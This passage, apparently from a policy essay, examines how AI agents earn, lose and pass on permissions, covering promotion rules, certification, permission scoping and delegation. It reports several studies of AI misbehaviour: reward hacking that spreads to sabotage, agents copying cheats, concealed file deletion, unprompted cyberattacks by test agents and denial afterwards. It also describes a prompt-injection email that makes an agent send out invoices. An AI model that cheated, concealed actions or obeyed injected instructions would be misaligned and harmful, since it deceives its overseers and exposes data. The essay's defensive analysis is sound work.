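| 4 | 2 | 4% | Yes, 4% is below 20% | Yes |

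After 200 replies, the skill qualifies for promotion if a manager agrees. The agent's refunds have their own count and stay where they were.

Two corrections in 50 replies are weak evidence, though. An agent with a long-run correction rate of 8 percent would have a 23 percent chance of needing two or fewer corrections in 50 replies.

After a promotion, the formula also still uses windows from before it in the comparison. If the fifth window's rate is also 4 percent, it is lower than the second window's 14 percent, so the skill could qualify for the next state after only 50 more replies, without improving further. A company could prevent this by comparing only windows since the last promotion.

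### A perfect record that never qualifies

Suppose another agent's replies need no corrections in any window. Its correction rate is zero in both the first and fourth windows. Because the rate hasn't fallen, the agent fails the improvement condition, and it will keep failing as long as it makes no mistakes. The shop would therefore promote the agent that started badly but not this one.

Chance also affects whether a very good agent meets both numerical conditions. If its long-run correction rate stays at 4 percent, it will meet them at about 36 percent of checks.

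Improvement shows that an agent is learning from its corrections, but a driving test measures only how well the learner drives now. The simplest fix is to drop the improvement requirement and ask for stronger evidence that the agent's current error rate is low.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts check a sample of an AI system's answers from a pilot, and the organization uses the results to choose a rule for which answers the system may release without review. The organization sets a maximum error rate for the released answers and a maximum probability that the rule will exceed that rate.

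A company testing a single rule would need 59 answers without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 5 percent. With two errors it would need 124 answers, so the shop's first agent would not qualify based on its fourth window. The paper's method needs more evidence because it compares several rules at once.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A correction rate counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If they never change a good reply, then:

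correction rate = true error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers did no better, an agent that got 20 percent of its replies wrong would have a correction rate of 0.20 × 0.136, or about 2.7 percent, well under the 5 percent ceiling. The ceiling would exclude only agents with a true error rate above about 37 percent. Reviewers with more at stake may well catch more, so the 13.6 percent figure illustrates the risk but isn't an estimate for other workplaces.

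The improvement condition makes this worse, because tired reviewers can make an agent look as if it is learning. The shop's four correction rates have at least two possible explanations:

| Window | Correction rate | True error rate if reviewers catch everything | Share caught if the true error rate stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 70% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 40% |
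| 4 | 4% | 4% | 20% |

Correction rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Reviewers who miss errors also weaken automatic demotion, which relies partly on the same rate. In the autonomous state, people step in only for exceptions, so even a serious decline in the agent's work may produce few corrections. The check for unfamiliar inputs doesn't depend on reviewers, but it doesn't catch mistakes on familiar work.

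Weber and Taneja recognize this danger. They want companies to monitor how carefully reviewers work, and they recommend "periodic seeded checks" with planted errors. But their promotion formula does not use the results. A company could use them by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, a correction rate of 4 percent would suggest a true error rate of about 5 percent. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

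*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI systems that write, defend and test software, suggests further checks. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. The company can also compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with its measured error rate, because someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it properly.

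Whether an agent qualifies can depend on how often human reviewers are assumed to succeed. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluated 496 policies that sent some of an agent's cases to human reviewers, and counted how many reached their reliability targets with 95 percent confidence. With the same evidence about the agents, 318 policies qualified when the paper assumed that human review succeeded 80 percent of the time, and 472 qualified when it assumed 85 percent.

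*Soei* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on reviewers. A coding agent receives an autonomy level for one class of tasks when it scores well enough on a fixed set of tests, and it loses the level automatically if repeated tests or live use show a decline, for instance after a model upgrade. An agent that does well from the start can qualify, because the standard is a fixed score. The tests still have to resemble the real work, and someone has to keep them up to date.

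### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers but did not test their promotion rule. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts. One AI model wrote the answers, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the answer used approved sources and whether it gave a realistic next step.

The agent averaged 0.717 when it had only a collection of professional material to search. It averaged 0.957 after Weber and Taneja turned that material into guides to the professional's method and style. The average fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers.

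Much of the problem with the new topic was not visible in the average. The score for giving a realistic next step was only 0.770 before the change and 0.905 after it. A company that tracked only the average might have missed the low score, which is a good reason to score each quality separately, as the paper argues.

These samples are small, come from one collection of material, and were scored by an AI model before any human review. The paper reports no confidence intervals. The pilot also did not measure correction rates or promote or demote any skill. It therefore offers some evidence that software can detect and repair a decline in quality, but no evidence that a low correction rate predicts good work without supervision.

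### A certificate from outside the company

A company that adopts the Digital Apprentice decides on its own agent's promotions. Feng and colleagues would involve an outside examiner, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a private firm. Their five levels of autonomy depend on the user's role, which they illustrate with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
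|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches it, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes articles |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes it, and asks the user for direction along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password or approval for an important step |
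| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or shut it off |

An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would give an examiner a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent never acts above that level. The examiner would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, instructions, tools or setting, though a minor change might get a faster review. California's driverless-car permits, by contrast, can stay valid after the manufacturer updates the driving software.

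The certificate would show that the agent stays within a limit, but not that it does the work well, so it is more like proof that a van's speed limiter works than like a driver's license.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first testing it without help. If it misses a set success rate, the examiner repeats the test with a little more user involvement each time until the agent reaches that rate. This method alone cannot distinguish an agent designed to wait for approval from one that fails without help. The difference matters for a certificate because an incompetent agent may stop needing help as soon as its developer installs a better model.

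An agent's level can also make it look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks "approve" poses similar risks to one that needs no click. They also warn that users at level 4 may approve requests without thinking.

Each certificate gives an agent one maximum level for a whole setting. An office agent with a level 4 certificate would have the same maximum for booking meeting rooms as for paying suppliers, unless the company treated these as separate settings. Its developer could still choose a lower level for payments, but the certificate would not require it.

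### Less permission than capability allows

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a method developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. It rates what an AI system is able to do from C1 to C5, and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5:

- A1: carry out one limited task when a person calls on it
- A2: give advice, while people take all the actions
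- A3: carry out a series of steps under supervision
- A4: pursue a goal within set limits, without supervision of each step
- A5: make and carry out decisions under policies set in advance.

The capability rating sets the highest permission the system can have, so a C3 system can get at most A3. Reviewers then lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company does not deploy the system in that form.

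One of ExxonMobil's systems can find a gap in data from drilling sensors, work out the cause and start a repair, which puts it at C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.

Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3, but the company only lets it give advice (A2), because engineers cannot undo the mistake of installing equipment of the wrong size deep in a well.

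These decisions take account of consequences, which a correction rate does not measure. If both systems needed corrections on 1 percent of their outputs, they would look equally ready under the Digital Apprentice's ceiling, even though one system's errors would be much harder to reverse. A company could combine both methods by setting a lower ceiling for irreversible work, or by never granting full autonomy for that work.

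Zheng and colleagues say the two cases demonstrate that the method manages risk effectively. The cases show how the company made its decisions, but the paper gives no figures on errors or incidents that would show whether the lower levels prevented harm.

Making capability an upper limit is also too strict for some simple tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and runs in the background all day without supervision. Although it has little ability to plan, it can't do much damage.

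ExxonMobil currently gives each system one permission level. Under the paper's proposal, individual workflows in the field-report system could move up to A3 as automatic checks for reversible tasks improve, so permission would be set by task.

The data-repair system also shows a risk of judging skills separately. Zheng and colleagues rate each of its component agents C3 but the whole system C4, because together the components can pursue a larger goal. Permissions can combine in a similar way. An agent that may read customer records and another that may email strangers could each be fairly safe, but one agent with both permissions could leak the records.

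### Credentials for one task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a September 2026 paper by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, tests a way to limit what an agent can reach during each task. Its system starts with the permissions a department may use. A small AI model then reads the task description and predicts which ones the task needs. Finally, fixed rules remove some dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites, except in departments whose work requires both.

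Noyan used 600 invented tasks at an imaginary company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. The model learned from 500 tasks, and the other 100 tested it. To measure exposure, Noyan gave more weight to more dangerous permissions and compared each design with an agent that always had all 15:

| Permissions the agent receives | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Everything its department may use | 27.9% |
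| Only what its department may use and the model predicts the task needs | 84.4% |

The large difference is good evidence that assigning permissions by job role gives an agent many that it doesn't need for a given task. But the measure also counts it as an improvement when a permission the task does need is removed, which happened in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Those tasks would fail or have to wait until someone granted the missing permission.

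Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and on average at least 90 percent of the permissions granted had to be necessary. None of the settings met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in 11 percent of tasks at its standard setting, compared with 21 percent for the small model. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model.

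The rules against dangerous combinations added nothing when the small model was working. When Noyan bypassed that model, the rules reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after the first would probably be better, but Noyan has not yet tested that.

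Some permissions were also too broad. "Read the database" covers both a public price list and the payroll, so the model could not grant access to one without the other. All the test tasks were legitimate, but an attacker who could influence a task's description might cause the model to grant more than the task needed.

Only about a ninth of the exposure that remained in the full system came from unnecessary permissions. The rest came from permissions the tasks required, and narrower credentials cannot remove that risk. An agent that needs to email a customer can still send a wrong or insulting message, so the company also needs to know how well it writes emails. Noyan's method could set what an agent can reach during a task, and a record of corrections could help decide how closely people supervise the agent.

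### Passing on part of an authority

A licensed driver can't lend her license to a friend, but an AI agent can often hand part of its work to another agent, along with the access the work requires. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero), proposes giving the second agent only the part of the first agent's authority that its own task needs. For example, an agent with access to a company's files could give another agent a digital token that only lets it read one project's folder. The second agent could add restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove any.

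This limits the damage if an attacker takes control of an agent at the end of the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that current agents often pass on authority without explicitly narrowing it, so an agent asked to summarize a document may also gain the power to change it. But the paper describes narrowing at every step as an intuition that a few early proposals share rather than a settled consensus.

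*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that passing authority along a chain of agents cannot increase it if each agent's permissions are among those of the agent before it and each agent keeps all the earlier restrictions. The last agent therefore cannot have a permission the first one lacked, however long the chain is. The proof assumes that the system checks every token and identifies exactly what it allows.

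The system also has to track shared limits. Suppose an agent with a budget of $500 gives five other agents permission to spend $500 each. None of them has more authority than the first agent, but together they could spend $2,500. The system must therefore deduct each purchase from a single balance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends budgets to the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data and the number of times agents can pass the work on. No limit can grow along the chain.

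Such checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which describes tests on 5,400 generated chains and a checking time of about 0.22 milliseconds per step. This is evidence that software can enforce the narrowing of permissions, but it doesn't show that the first agent chose the right permissions to pass on.

Tomašev and colleagues also want an agent's authority to depend on its reputation, so agents that have earned little trust would face spending caps and compulsory oversight. They warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. One of their remedies is to give it separate credentials for particular kinds of work, such as translating legal documents, instead of one overall score. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions and those it had passed on.

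To keep someone responsible in a long chain, the paper proposes points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask a human for new authority. In practice, a company would have to back any liability the agent accepts. The paper reports no experiments.

### One level or many

The designs differ in how much work a single permission covers:

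| Design | What one permission or level covers | Does it vary by task? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Apprentice* | One skill | Yes |
| *Soei* | One class of coding tasks | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues' certificates | One agent in one setting | No |
| Zheng and colleagues' allowed levels | One deployed system | Not yet, though some workflows may move up separately |
| Noyan's credentials | One task | Yes |
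| Tomašev and colleagues' delegation | The part of a task that an agent passes on | Yes |

A single level can work well for a system that does one kind of job, such as repairing sensor data, and is easy to explain to outsiders. It works poorly for an agent that handles a whole office's work, because a level strict enough for payments makes people waste time approving room bookings, while one suited to room bookings gives the agent too much freedom with payments.

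Permission by skill avoids that compromise, but someone has to decide how broad a skill is. "Answering customers" could include telling someone where a parcel is and promising a $400 refund. If the shop counted these as one skill, the agent could earn permission to promise refunds by answering hundreds of easy questions about parcels. Utah had a similar problem with Doctronic before it began counting each group of medications separately.

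*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a policy under which a company would need fresh justification for any change that let an agent do even one consequential thing it could not do before. Raising a refund limit from $50 to $60 would count, as would removing an approval step. Earlier evidence would help only if it still applied to the agent and its new permission. The policy could also require a waiting period between changes, so that an agent's permissions did not keep rising and falling. A busy company might find it tedious to justify every such change, but doing so would stop a permission from growing through a series of changes that each seemed too small to check.

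## Does good conduct in one task predict good conduct in another?

A shop that lets its agent answer questions about parcels but checks every refund assumes that a good record with parcels is weak evidence of how the agent will handle refunds. If an agent fit for one task is fit for the rest, separate permissions waste effort, because the shop could test the agent once and grant it everything. If conduct in one task is no evidence of conduct in another, the shop needs a test for every task, and a failure in one is no reason to worry about the others.

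Human abilities are only partly linked, since adolescents can reason like adults years before they have an adult's self-control. An AI agent's ability and conduct may also vary separately. An agent can get a refund wrong because it misreads an exchange rate, or it can mark the refund as paid without paying it. More accurate reading would prevent the first error but not the false record.

### The same ranking, very different levels

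People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean these correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern among AI models. It compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank them. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the correlations also imply how often the better of two models on one benchmark is the better on another:

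| Benchmarks compared | Median rank correlation | Same model is better on both |
|---|---|---|
| From the same category | 0.79 | About 80% of the time |
| From different categories | 0.68 | About 75% of the time |

One benchmark is quite informative about another, even of a different kind, given that guessing would be right half the time. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, because a newer model beats a much older one at almost anything. A company choosing among models released this month should expect less agreement between benchmarks.

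Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the patterns that explain most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. It found one large pattern, general capability, and a second that was only borderline significant. Epoch AI named the second pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

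A ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete without help half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human professional takes. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer through its screen were up to a hundred times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Models have since improved at this, so the gap may be smaller. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

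Both findings can be true. Suppose one model can handle eight-hour programming tasks and five-minute tasks in a graphical interface, while another can handle only tasks half as long in each category. Both benchmarks would rank the first model higher, but neither model should be given an hour-long travel booking on a website. A company can therefore sensibly use one broad test to choose an agent, but it needs to test the agent on each task to decide whether to allow it.

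A time horizon would be a poor basis for a license, because few companies would authorize an agent to do tasks that it fails half the time. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty hours.

### Training one fault into a model

Misconduct learned in one task can spread to very different tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues had selected questions that brought out the effect, and the rate on a wider set was much lower.

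*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control groups where the examples contained secure code or presented insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change.

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in November 2025, with training closer to what companies use for their products. It concerned reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check without doing the work, for instance by making a test program stop early and report success. The researchers gave a model documents that described such cheats, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Around when the model began cheating in more than 2 percent of attempts, its behavior got worse on all six misconduct tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

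Anthropic's usual safety training, which used chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An examiner who tested it only through conversation would have missed the misbehavior.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct mostly did not follow. As with Betley and colleagues' educational examples, bad behavior spread much less when someone had asked for it. After a failure, a company should therefore find out whether its agent broke a rule or carried out a bad instruction.

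Yudelson and Ivanov found a narrower spread of misconduct when they trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models also cheated on tasks with a different structure, but they did not develop the more extreme misconduct that Anthropic saw. The choice of models may partly explain this, because other experiments had also produced little broad misconduct in GPT-OSS. Together, the experiments support the conclusion that cheating leads to more cheating more strongly than the conclusion that it leads to sabotage.

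All of them changed the models through training. Cheating on a task does not by itself make an agent worse, because its model stays the same. The cheating matters because it may be a sign of faults left by earlier training. It can do further damage if the company trains the agent on the agent's own approved work, because any cheating that reviewers missed becomes an example to imitate.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

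Agents can also pick up misconduct without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied its contents.

Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

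Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record, so they had nothing to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. This is the most direct evidence that conduct carries over between tasks, because the two groups differed only in what Vaid had shown them. The 32 percent is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work. In a related experiment, Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which practically invites cheating, and a third cheated in the first round.

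In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that suspends an agent for cheating should also remove its work from any record that other agents read, because they could learn how to cheat from it even if it is marked "rejected".

### One average for 25 scenarios

Companies rarely run experiments like these on the agents they buy, but they can look up how often different models cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests in December 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the cheating score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent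 had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The choice of model therefore greatly affects the risk of cheating, whatever work the agent does.

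Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 must each have cheated in more than half of the 25 scenarios. Gemini's cheating rate averaged 62.8 percent. Cheating every time in 15 scenarios would give only 60 percent, so it must have cheated in at least 16. By the same reasoning, Grok must have cheated in at least 13.

A low average is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 could reach 4.1 percent by cheating about once in 25 runs in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. In the first case, a company would have to do some monitoring of all the agent's work. In the second, it could withhold that kind of task and monitor the rest less. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which are more useful than the average for deciding on a permission. But the sample is small. The overall rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to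 7.8 percent, and the rate for any one environment will be less certain.

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark, often using elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria. On a web-research benchmark, Anthropic found that the same model only sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked up the answers.

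Gray Swan's other benchmarks also bear on whether good conduct is general. For the two misuse tests in this table, the figure is the chance that someone seeking help with a weapon gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt:

| Model | Cheating on tasks | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

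The three models rank in the same order on all of these tests, which could mean that some developers are more careful than others. But three models from two companies are a very small sample, and the order changes on another test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. An agent that resists attackers can still cheat, so a company needs to know about both.

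### Hacking outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in its own laboratory. It was studying how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28, 2026, and discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organizations.

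Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 such attacks, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The conditions explain some of this behavior. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI believes this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't thought that models with safety training needed instructions to avoid deceiving people, so it gave none. The agents had permission to hack, but only within a test, and nothing in their environment enforced that limit.

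A week earlier, AISI had published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which defined cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. The study would have given a company some warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, though it covered breaking the rules of a test rather than attacking strangers.

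When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent what it did is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work.

The unsolvable tasks matter for ordinary permissions too. An agent that has honestly booked 500 train tickets has only shown how it behaves when tickets are available. The company should also ask it to book a sold-out train and check whether it reports the problem, buys from a dubious reseller or invents a booking number.

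### Permissions that are safe only apart

Even an agent that behaves well in every task can become dangerous when its permissions combine. Suppose an office assistant may read customer files, read incoming email and send messages. An attacker sends the office an email containing hidden text that tells any AI reading it to send last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent reads the email as part of its job, follows the instruction, finds the invoices and sends them.

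The theft needs all three permissions:

| Permission removed | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent has no invoices to send |
| Exposure to untrusted text | The attacker has no way to give it instructions |
| Sending messages out | The invoices cannot leave the office |

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out, which lets an attacker steal the data through the agent. Testing each permission separately would not reveal this risk, because the agent could file invoices, sort email and write polite replies perfectly well. Removing one of the three permissions prevents this kind of theft but not other attacks. An agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to delete files could still delete them on an attacker's orders.

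Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' defenses. In the one held in November, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. If hidden instructions in emails succeeded at the lower rate, about three of every 1,000 hostile emails would still work.

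A company can't test every combination. The 15 kinds of permission in Noyan's imaginary company form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. The company can more easily label each permission by whether it exposes private data, lets in outside text or sends anything out, and have a program look for agents with permissions of all three kinds. The labels have to be broad, because an agent can also send data out by opening a web address that contains it. The program must also check agents that work together. If one agent copies private invoices to a shared folder and another reads that folder, handles outside email and sends replies, the second agent can still send the invoices out.

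American law handles drinking and driving in a similar way. A 25-year-old can both hold a driver's license and buy whiskey. She commits a crime if she drives with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or higher, or 0.05 percent in Utah. The limit is much lower for drivers under 21. The law restricts using the two permissions together, and the 25-year-old can drive again once she is sober.

Software could apply the same idea to the office assistant. The assistant would keep all three permissions, but once it had read both private data and a stranger's email in one session, a person would have to approve anything it sent. In a new session, it could again send messages without approval. The company would give up less this way than by permanently removing one of the three permissions. The approach resembles Noyan's untested idea of blocking a permission only when an agent tries to use it after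 using another.

Unlike the effects of alcohol, text in an agent's memory does not wear off by itself. If the agent saves a note containing an instruction from a hostile email, the instruction may return in a session weeks later. The software would have to record where each saved note came from and treat it as untrusted whenever the agent reads it again.

### When one failure should affect other permissions

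Legislators have sometimes taken away a person's permission for one activity because of a failure in another. Federal law generally bars people convicted of a felony from having guns, even if the crime was not violent, and states can suspend the driver's license of a parent who owes child support. The gun rule treats a crime as evidence of general untrustworthiness. The child-support rule is meant to make the parent pay, regardless of how well he drives. Companies have no use for suspending permissions as a form of pressure, because an agent does not need its permissions the way a parent needs a car. When an agent fails at one task, they should suspend its permissions for other tasks only if the failure is evidence that it would be dangerous in those tasks too.

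How far the evidence extends depends on the cause of the failure:

| Failure | Other permissions to suspend |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads an exchange rate | Work that uses foreign currencies |
| It follows hidden instructions in an email | Tasks where it reads outsiders' text and could do harm |
| It deletes another team's file and hides the fact | All consequential actions without a person's approval |
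| It carries out a bad instruction correctly | None, once someone has corrected the instruction |

Concealment justifies the widest suspension, partly because much of what the company knows about the agent's other tasks comes from the agent's own reports. California's DMV was concerned for a similar reason when Cruise left out part of what its car had done. The experiments by Vaid and by Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that cheating carries over to new tasks more readily than a mistake with exchange rates would.

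How much one instance of cheating should change a company's expectations also depends on what it already knows about the agent. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new, unfamiliar agent cheats half the time at everything, and a 90 percent chance that it cheats only 1 percent of the time. The company would expect cheating in about 6 percent of tasks. If the agent cheats on its first task, the chance that it cheats half the time rises to 85 percent, and the company should expect cheating in about 43 percent of its tasks, including kinds it has never tried. If the agent had first completed 100 tasks of different kinds honestly, one instance of cheating would barely change the estimate, provided that reviewers would have caught earlier cheating and nobody had updated the agent.

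An agent's known rate of cheating matters for the same reason. An agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and does 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. Suspending all its permissions each time would make it useless, and employees might not report small failures if they knew a report would stop all their work. The company could reserve the wide suspension for serious or concealed misconduct, and for when the agent cheats clearly more often than expected.

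A suspended agent can keep reading and drafting while a person approves anything with outside effects. Similarly, Nolla must return every acne prescription to physician review after a severe adverse event. If the cause is in the model, the company should apply the suspension to every agent that runs on it.

An agent that misread an exchange rate can regain its permissions by passing a test on currencies. If an agent cheated and hid it, passing a test on the same task isn't enough, because the agent may have stopped using that trick but still cheat in other ways. The company should test it on several unrelated tasks, including some it can't complete without cheating, and restore its permissions one at a time.
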